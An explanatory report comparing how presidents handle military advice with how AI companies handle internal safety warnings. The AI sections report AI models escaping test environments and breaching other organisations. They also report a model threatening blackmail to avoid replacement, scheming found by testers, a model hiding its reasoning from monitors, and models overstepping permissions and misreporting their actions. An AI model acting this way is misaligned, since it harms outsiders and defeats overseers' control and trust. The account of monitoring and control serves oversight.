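According to Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), Obama complained that the military had given him only one real option. It had formally presented three, of about 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000 troops, but the largest was more than the military could supply and the smallest would mostly have provided trainers. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, developed a 20,000-troop alternative at Biden's request, although the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, objected.

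The generals had a reasonable defence, because Obama had already set ambitious goals for Afghanistan in March and they didn't think a smaller force could meet them. To get different options, Obama had to reconsider the goals. Likewise, an AI executive who asks safety staff only how to launch by June will receive several options that all meet that date.

Obama sent 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and announced that they would start coming home in July 2011. He then withdrew them faster than Mullen and Petraeus had advised. A commentary carried by KUNC (2011) called the decision "extraordinarily risky" and poorly explained, but within the president's rights.

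#### The 2021 withdrawal

Sworn testimony makes it easier to check what the military recommended before the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. President Biden ordered all US troops out in April, and the government in Kabul fell to the Taliban in August. A few days later Biden told ABC News he couldn't recall any military adviser telling him to keep 2,500 troops in the country.

On 28 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who had overseen the war, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had held exactly that view and had expected the Afghan forces, and eventually the government, to collapse after a full withdrawal. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he had agreed. Neither would describe private conversations with Biden, but Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin testified that the president had received and considered their input.

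Biden therefore seems to have heard the advice and rejected it. The interview is still a problem, because the public can't hold a leader responsible for overruling a warning that the leader denies receiving.

The collapse supports the generals' forecast, though they hadn't expected it so soon. It doesn't prove that keeping 2,500 troops would have been better. The Taliban had largely stopped attacking US forces under a 2020 agreement that required those forces to leave, and might have resumed attacks if the troops had stayed. When a senator asked Milley why he had not resigned, he answered that resigning because the president had rejected his advice would be "an incredible act of political defiance".

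### Why presidents want the generals' support

Leaders care about leaks and unanimity partly because voters listen to the military. In a survey experiment published in 2018, James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp told some members of a national sample of Americans that senior military leaders supported or opposed using force abroad. The military's opposition reduced public support by about 7 percentage points on average, while its endorsement raised support by about 3. These effects are moderate, and outside an experiment people would also hear from politicians and the press, but a 7-point drop can turn a narrow majority into a minority.

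In a June 2019 survey, Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport found that many Americans don't accept that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong. Respondents were very willing to defer to officers on when to use force. Their views also depended on who was in power. Democrats, who disliked President Donald Trump, were more willing than Republicans to let the military act as a check on him.

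A president who plans to overrule the generals therefore has an incentive to hide or soften the disagreement. Payne (2023) uses the Iraq War to identify strategies civilian leaders use to avoid a political penalty for going against the military. Replacing a commander can help a president avoid that penalty, as well as serve a military purpose. By September 2007, Petraeus was defending the surge before Congress.

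### The removals of 2025–26

Since Trump returned to office in 2025, he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have removed or pushed out more than two dozen military leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). They include General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the heads of the Army and Navy. Știrile ProTV's *„Curățenie” masivă la Pentagon*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that over 80 officers have been removed or denied promotion.

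Hegseth says he is cutting senior officers because the military has too many of them and some put "woke" policies ahead of fighting. He also calls the cuts a matter of "accountability". He said of Brown that a president should be able to choose his own adviser, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. The Pentagon gave no reason for many other removals or cited only a loss of confidence. Military officials told *The New York Times* that Hegseth wanted leaders who shared his political views.

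In September 2026 Hegseth announced a 20% reduction in generals and admirals. But 851 were on active duty in July, up from 831 in May 2025, according to the latest Pentagon figures, reported in Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026). The services have until 1 January to finish the cuts.

The case most relevant to candour is the removal of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June 2025 news outlets reported the agency's early assessment that US strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, and in August the administration removed him. The timing doesn't prove that the assessment was the reason, but other analysts may suspect it was.

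#### Have officers become less candid?

The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from anonymous officials. In February 2026, days before the United States went to war with Iran, *Balancing act* (Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky, 2026) reported that General Dan Caine, Brown's successor, had raised concerns inside the Pentagon about the scale of a war and possible American casualties. One source said that he was "definitely pulling punches" with Trump. Caine's spokesman denied this and said that Caine gave leaders a full range of options and the risks of each. Trump wrote that Caine thought a war would be "easily won".

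Caine's supporters say a chairman shouldn't push his own policy. That defence works only if Trump heard about the risks as clearly as Caine's Pentagon colleagues did, which outsiders can't check.

Other commanders objected in writing six months later, after Hegseth ordered longer deployments to the Middle East in a classified document that the Pentagon issues twice a month. The commanders responsible for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America, and the Navy's top admiral, answered "non-concur", meaning they disagreed but would obey. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Hit With Rare Pushback From Top Military Brass*, summarising a *Washington Post* report, adds that the Army and Air Force agreed but warned of significant risk. The Pentagon called the report "fake news". According to RMF24's *„Nie do utrzymania”. Dowódcy w armii USA alarmują ws. Iranu*, such objections are not unusual, but an official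 told the *Post* these were blunter than normal.

If the report is accurate, a year and a half of removals had not stopped senior officers from disagreeing with Hegseth in writing. The procedure may have helped, since commanders are asked whether they concur and can object in their answer. An officer who raises the same concern unprompted has to interrupt a plan already under way. But the objections then leaked, which may make future commanders more careful about what they write.

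In October Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's top planner. About a year earlier, he had pushed out Sylvia's predecessor, who had reportedly clashed with him for months. Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, says the reason for Sylvia's removal is unclear, although an anonymous source cited a lack of confidence.

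## AI company launches that went ahead despite internal warnings

Outsiders learn about warnings inside AI companies mostly from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own post-mortems. No commission has questioned everyone involved, as one did after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For five releases or tests, though, there is enough evidence to trace a warning at least part of the way to the people who decided whether to go ahead.

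| Release or test | Who warned | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | OpenAI, according to press reports | Sworn testimony that the test came before a safety review; Microsoft's later confirmation of the test |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Two risk reviewers and many other employees | Anonymous employees, screenshots and a recording |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Staff who objected to rushed testing | Anonymous employees on both sides, who agree about the schedule |
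| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI's own post-mortem |
| Models under test, 2026 | Two employees who emailed executives | Messages that reporters saw |

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was planning to build GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced and still unreleased model, into the Bing search engine. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was responsible for reviewing new models for major risks before the public used them. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for that review.

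On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the replies, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. After the new Bing launched in February 2023, it gave other users similarly disturbing answers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described Microsoft's India test to The New York Times in June 2024. According to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article, he had heard from others that Microsoft lacked the board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

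In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India even though OpenAI had advised against it. Microsoft then confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam. Kokotajlo's 2024 account was therefore right about the central fact, although people had good reasons to doubt it at the time, since it was second-hand and Microsoft flatly denied it.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified under oath the following month in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell said Microsoft deployed GPT-4 before the board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to get used to following its safety process before its models became more powerful.

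Nobody had submitted the test to the board, so the board could not advise on it. If The New Yorker is right, OpenAI's objection did reach Microsoft, but Microsoft controlled Bing and could proceed anyway. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, called the incident "kind of completely ignored". This part of the story depends on former employees' accounts, and Shaw said that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. If the former employees are right, though, Microsoft learned that it could skip the review without consequences. In Feaver's model of military obedience, too, detecting disobedience does not deter it unless someone acts on what they find.

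In several documents from around May 2022, Microsoft ethicists and other employees warned that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times reprint. That October, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team into other groups. In a recording described in Axios' *Microsoft, Google race to bring generative AI to the office* (2023), John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 and laid off the rest of the team a month later. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that experts across the company had worked on Bing and that hundreds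 of employees still worked on ethics.

#### Did OpenAI skip its own review?

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared another model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. This may be the same episode, but a lawyer's argument is not evidence. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety board.

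If Murati's account is correct, the review failed because a senior executive could waive it verbally. If the legal team had to confirm every exemption in writing, nobody would have to rely on the chief executive's word.

### Google's Bard

Google had kept its chatbot Meena from the public because it considered the system too risky. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told research and safety executives that releasing AI products was now the priority. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, recalled Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

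The new priority affected the standards Gennai's group applied. Google scored each product's readiness for release in several categories. Products still needed 100% for child safety, but Gennai told the group at a December meeting that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg reprint, describes the meeting.

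One employee who tested Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023, an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message group, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a formal risk evaluation recommending that Google block Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' role to say whether Google should proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Gennai told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business,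 who approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

Both sides agree that Gennai changed the evaluation, but they disagree about whether the new version made Bard look safer, which comparing the two versions would settle. Bloomberg had screenshots of employees' comments and the Times had the recording, but the claim that Gennai softened the evaluation comes from anonymous sources.

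Gennai's defence has some merit, because assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it are different jobs. But the senior leaders still needed to know that two of the company's reviewers thought Bard was not ready. Gennai could have left their recommendation in place and added her disagreement. NASA's senior managers similarly did not know before the Challenger launch that Thiokol's engineers had objected to it.

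Some Google employees thought the company had checked Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. The way Google handled internal warnings about Bard may have done more lasting damage than the launch. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024 for GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began. Testers then squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week despite employees' complaints, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. Unnamed sources put safety testing at nine days, according to Fortune (2024).

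A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a different view, saying that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs, scheduled human evaluators in several cities and warned the SAG that it would have little time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

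The fallback plan was a good idea because a bad result could change which model OpenAI released without forcing anyone to cancel the launch, so executives had less reason to resist bad news. But the plan could work only if staff found the problem within the week and the SAG understood it in the little time left, and this tight schedule threatened the quality of the advice.

The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new testing procedure as an afterthought. Nobody told the Washington Post that the model was dangerous. The main facts are solid because OpenAI's critics and its defender, who all spoke anonymously, agree on them.

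Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned days after the launch. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities rather than a dispute over this test.

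### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, and it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why it had released the update despite internal warnings. This is the best documented of the five cases because OpenAI has itself described setting the advice aside.

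#### How the fault got in

OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored the model's responses. It added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff considered it alone.

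The company then ran several kinds of check:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user could do.
- An A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one on a small share of users, suggested that people liked the update.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

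The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy.

#### Why the numbers won

OpenAI's test results for the update were favourable, but a few experts were uneasy about it. The decision-makers launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the experts' vibe checks.

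The measurements looked like several reasons to launch, but they were almost no use for detecting this fault. No automated test measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it whether or not it had become sycophantic.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious personality fault. Testers sense something wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the chance of a fault to 40%:

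(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.

Now the measurements come back clean. If they would pass 90% of sound updates but only 20% of faulty ones, the chance of a fault falls to about 13%, and launching may be reasonable:

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13.

If the measurements cannot detect the fault, faulty and sound updates pass equally often, and the chance of a fault stays at 40%. An executive therefore needs to ask whether the test results would have been different if the testers were right.

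The decision-makers have a reasonable defense, since a company that stopped for every vague worry would release very little. OpenAI did not publish how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they complained about half of those updates instead of 10%, a complaint would raise the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 12%.

OpenAI could have delayed the update rather than launching it or giving it up. A few more days of conversation with the model might have turned the warning that it seemed "slightly off" into a specific claim that staff could test, such as "it agrees with everything I say".

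#### What followed

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let willing users try a model early.

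The commitment on qualitative signals matters most for safety staff because testers' concerns can now stop a launch without numbers to support them. Someone still has to decide how strong those concerns must be. OpenAI did not reveal who made the April decision, how many testers had doubts or whether any recommended a delay. The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, so the advice failed when they weighed it, though it may have lost some force earlier if they heard only a summary.

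### The monitoring warnings at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring models under test. Executives replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to the warning (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, New York Times, 29 September 2026).

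In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and breached Hugging Face and other organisations.

OpenAI had also missed warnings closer to the event. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity during a test, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed unauthorised behaviour about a month earlier. In August OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

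The emails and the alert failed at different steps. Before any harm had occurred, the employees raised a specific concern with people who could act on it, but the executives turned them down. The June alert seems to have stopped much lower in the company, with on-call staff who misjudged what they were seeing.

Better monitoring might therefore not have been enough. More monitoring would have produced more alerts like the one in June, and staff working to the same schedule might have dismissed those as well. However, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that got out, which supports the two employees' view.

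The executives did reply, so the headline's word "ignored" isn't quite right. A schedule can be a good reason to accept a small risk, but the reported reply included no estimate of the risk and no argument that the existing monitoring was adequate. The executives could see how slower tests would hurt OpenAI, whereas much of the danger fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now requires a written justification, and a release date alone would not meet that requirement.

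The concern was also easy to set aside because of its timing. The employees were worried about how OpenAI ran its tests, while most of the company's formal safety process dealt with the results. The SAG could review a model's results before a release without learning that nobody was monitoring the model during the tests. OpenAI's later staged reviews partly address this.

#### OpenAI's response and the strength of the evidence

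Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some AI development. Pusateri added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security, and did not deny, in the statement the Times published, that the exchange took place. According to employees cited in the full report, which DT Next carries, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved. The Times did not name the executives who answered the emails.

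The reporters saw messages, so this account is stronger than one based only on employees' memories. The public still can't read the whole exchange or judge how urgent the emails sounded. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who are anonymous. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed.

Other people described similar treatment. Two OpenAI employees said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed the concerns or acted on them too slowly. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote to Hacktron's researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. Pusateri said the company took immediate action on the flaws that outside researchers reported.

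### How far the record extends beyond OpenAI

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. These disclosures cover the models' behavior and don't establish whether staff had warned executives beforehand. In sworn testimony, Campbell agreed with OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but this is little evidence of how xAI's executives treat warnings.

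Four of the five cases involve OpenAI's models, partly because witnesses have testified under oath in a trial against the company, former employees have spoken out, and the company published a frank post-mortem. A company whose staff never talk to reporters would look better on this kind of evidence, even if its executives listened less. Kokotajlo, who blames OpenAI for poor security and careless training, told the Times that other AI companies were not much better.

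Journalists are also more likely to report warnings that came true or that executives rejected. They rarely write about a specialist who wrongly predicted trouble before a successful launch, or an executive who quietly agreed to wait. These cases therefore can't show how often AI companies override their safety staff, or how often they are right to. In late September 2026, the same week the Times described the ignored emails, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns.

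## AI company releases that were delayed, restricted or stopped

AI companies have also changed their plans because of safety judgements. Outsiders know about these cases mostly from the companies' own announcements. These give dates and test results that leaks rarely contain, but they seldom reveal who argued for going ahead.

The first famous case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI introduced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. When it released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, and critics now treat the episode as an example of excessive caution. The Decoder recounts that Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia in 2019, doubted at the time that the staged release was useful because others could easily replicate the work.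 Huyen's objection applies whenever competitors are about to match a model that a company is holding back, since the delay protects people only until somebody else releases something similar.

A company has more reason to be cautious about a release it cannot reverse. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. Altman said the company needed more safety tests because it could not recall the model once it was out. Safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer, and the executive leading the project said the team wanted to be proud of it in every respect, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Liberal.gr. OpenAI released the model in August.

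### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before the model's launch in May 2025. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. The company explained that the snapshot had followed harmful instructions far too readily, said further training had largely fixed this, and released a later version.

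Apollo had test results to support its advice, and Anthropic could follow it easily because it was still training the model. The advice affected which version of Opus 4 Anthropic released, but not whether it released the model.

Anthropic launched Opus 4 despite other alarming results. In one of the company's own tests, the model frequently threatened to expose an engineer's affair after learning, in a contrived scenario, that a newer system would replace it. Anthropic released it with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, according to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*.

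### Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of its test container and message their colleague Sam Bowman, who then received an email from it, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations instead of selling it to everyone. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

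A hypothetical example shows why a company might prefer giving a model only to trusted defenders at first over releasing it fully or not at all. Suppose that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, that defenders can repair 40 a week with its help, and that attackers will get a comparable model in 26 weeks. Defenders who start immediately will finish in 25 weeks. If the company withholds the model from everyone for the first ten weeks, defenders will repair only 640 flaws before attackers get a comparable model, leaving 360 to exploit. With a full release, attackers can start on the same day as defenders.

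In practice, OpenAI had a model that might be this dangerous within four months, sooner than Graham's range.

Six weeks before it restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, so that commitment can't explain the decision. The model's behaviour in tests, and how seriously executives took it, seem to have mattered more. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to attract investors, according to AInauten's *'Too powerful for the public'*. The announcement may well have helped the company's image, but that doesn't show the decision was insincere. OpenAI's later findings about its own model, Astra, make Anthropic's claims about hacking ability easier to believe.

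### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 and released the model four weeks later. Its training pauses and its decision on the next version overlapped with that work:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, and paused some work on it |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run was still on hold |
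| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent reached the internet, then paused other work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training without internet access |

OpenAI reached its August conclusion after only a few days of tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The preset threshold made it easier to act early, because staff did not have to prove Astra was dangerous before the company tightened security.

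By September the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well again, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. It also built an attack on a well-protected browser that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

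#### The safeguards at release

OpenAI released Astra first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying users, but not to users on the free or cheapest plans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on separate programs to detect misuse.

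OpenAI also set traps for both models, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether they would attack nearby systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol tried to attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is safe, and six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

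The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. Both claims could be correct, because a model can behave better than another in some tests and worse in others.

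OpenAI's own testing also produced evidence against releasing Astra. The model was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed these results in its *Safety overview* (2026) but released the model, pointing out that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company was extending its monitoring to customers' use of Astra while the model's reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

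In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI didn't name who approved the release or disclose the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Under OpenAI's framework the group only makes recommendations, so the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated.

### The training pauses of August and September

The August pause affected training as well as Astra's release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Researchers who wanted to continue now had to show that their training runs were secure enough.

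OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alerts. In June, on-call staff had let a test continue after a monitoring alert. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

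In the next incident, on 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web but found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the August rule applied to this alert, that was five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the one involved. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company's safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Having that assumption in writing made it easier to justify a pause. The company's reason for thinking the training was safe no longer held, so nobody had to prove that contacting the chatbot had caused harm.

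OpenAI has since introduced a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The monitoring system can trigger a stop automatically. This may help more than the 35-second limit if most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

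OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had contacted the chatbot, in October, but held it back over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, GPT-6.1 sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this might be unsafe, or misreported its own actions. It was less "lazy" than earlier models, but Jain said that training a model to persist when a task gets difficult can also make it overstep its instructions.

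Safety staff could compare these results with GPT-6 Astra's and show that the new model was worse. The testers who sensed something wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 had no such measurements. After withdrawing that update, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

Withholding GPT-6.1 was a relatively easy decision, however. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the previous week, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the same base model. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since GPT-6.1 would not have been good for users, Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model that ignores limits and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a safety risk,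 so product managers had their own reasons to agree with Jain. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous but very popular model.

### Working safeguards or caution after a scandal?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports both views, lists several senior safety staff who had recently left. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI became cautious because the Hugging Face incident had made carelessness more damaging to the company. According to ITPro, California's lawsuit lists that incident among 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents.

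OpenAI's record partly supports the less flattering explanation. Months before the incident, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, but the executives put the release schedule first. After the incident, OpenAI followed much the same advice and required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of its strongest models. It estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

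The slowdown of Astra is less easily explained as a response to scandal, because OpenAI had set the Critical threshold long before the incident and Astra wasn't involved. But executives still had to decide to honour the threshold, and they did so just weeks after that very public failure.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the Hugging Face incident, so companies don't always need a scandal to restrict a release. But in August, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that the company didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out. The two companies had different models and protections, so both decisions could have been reasonable.

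### Models that some staff think are too dangerous to release

Delaying a model until its safeguards improve makes sense only if they can improve enough, which some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt. Axios reported their concerns on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

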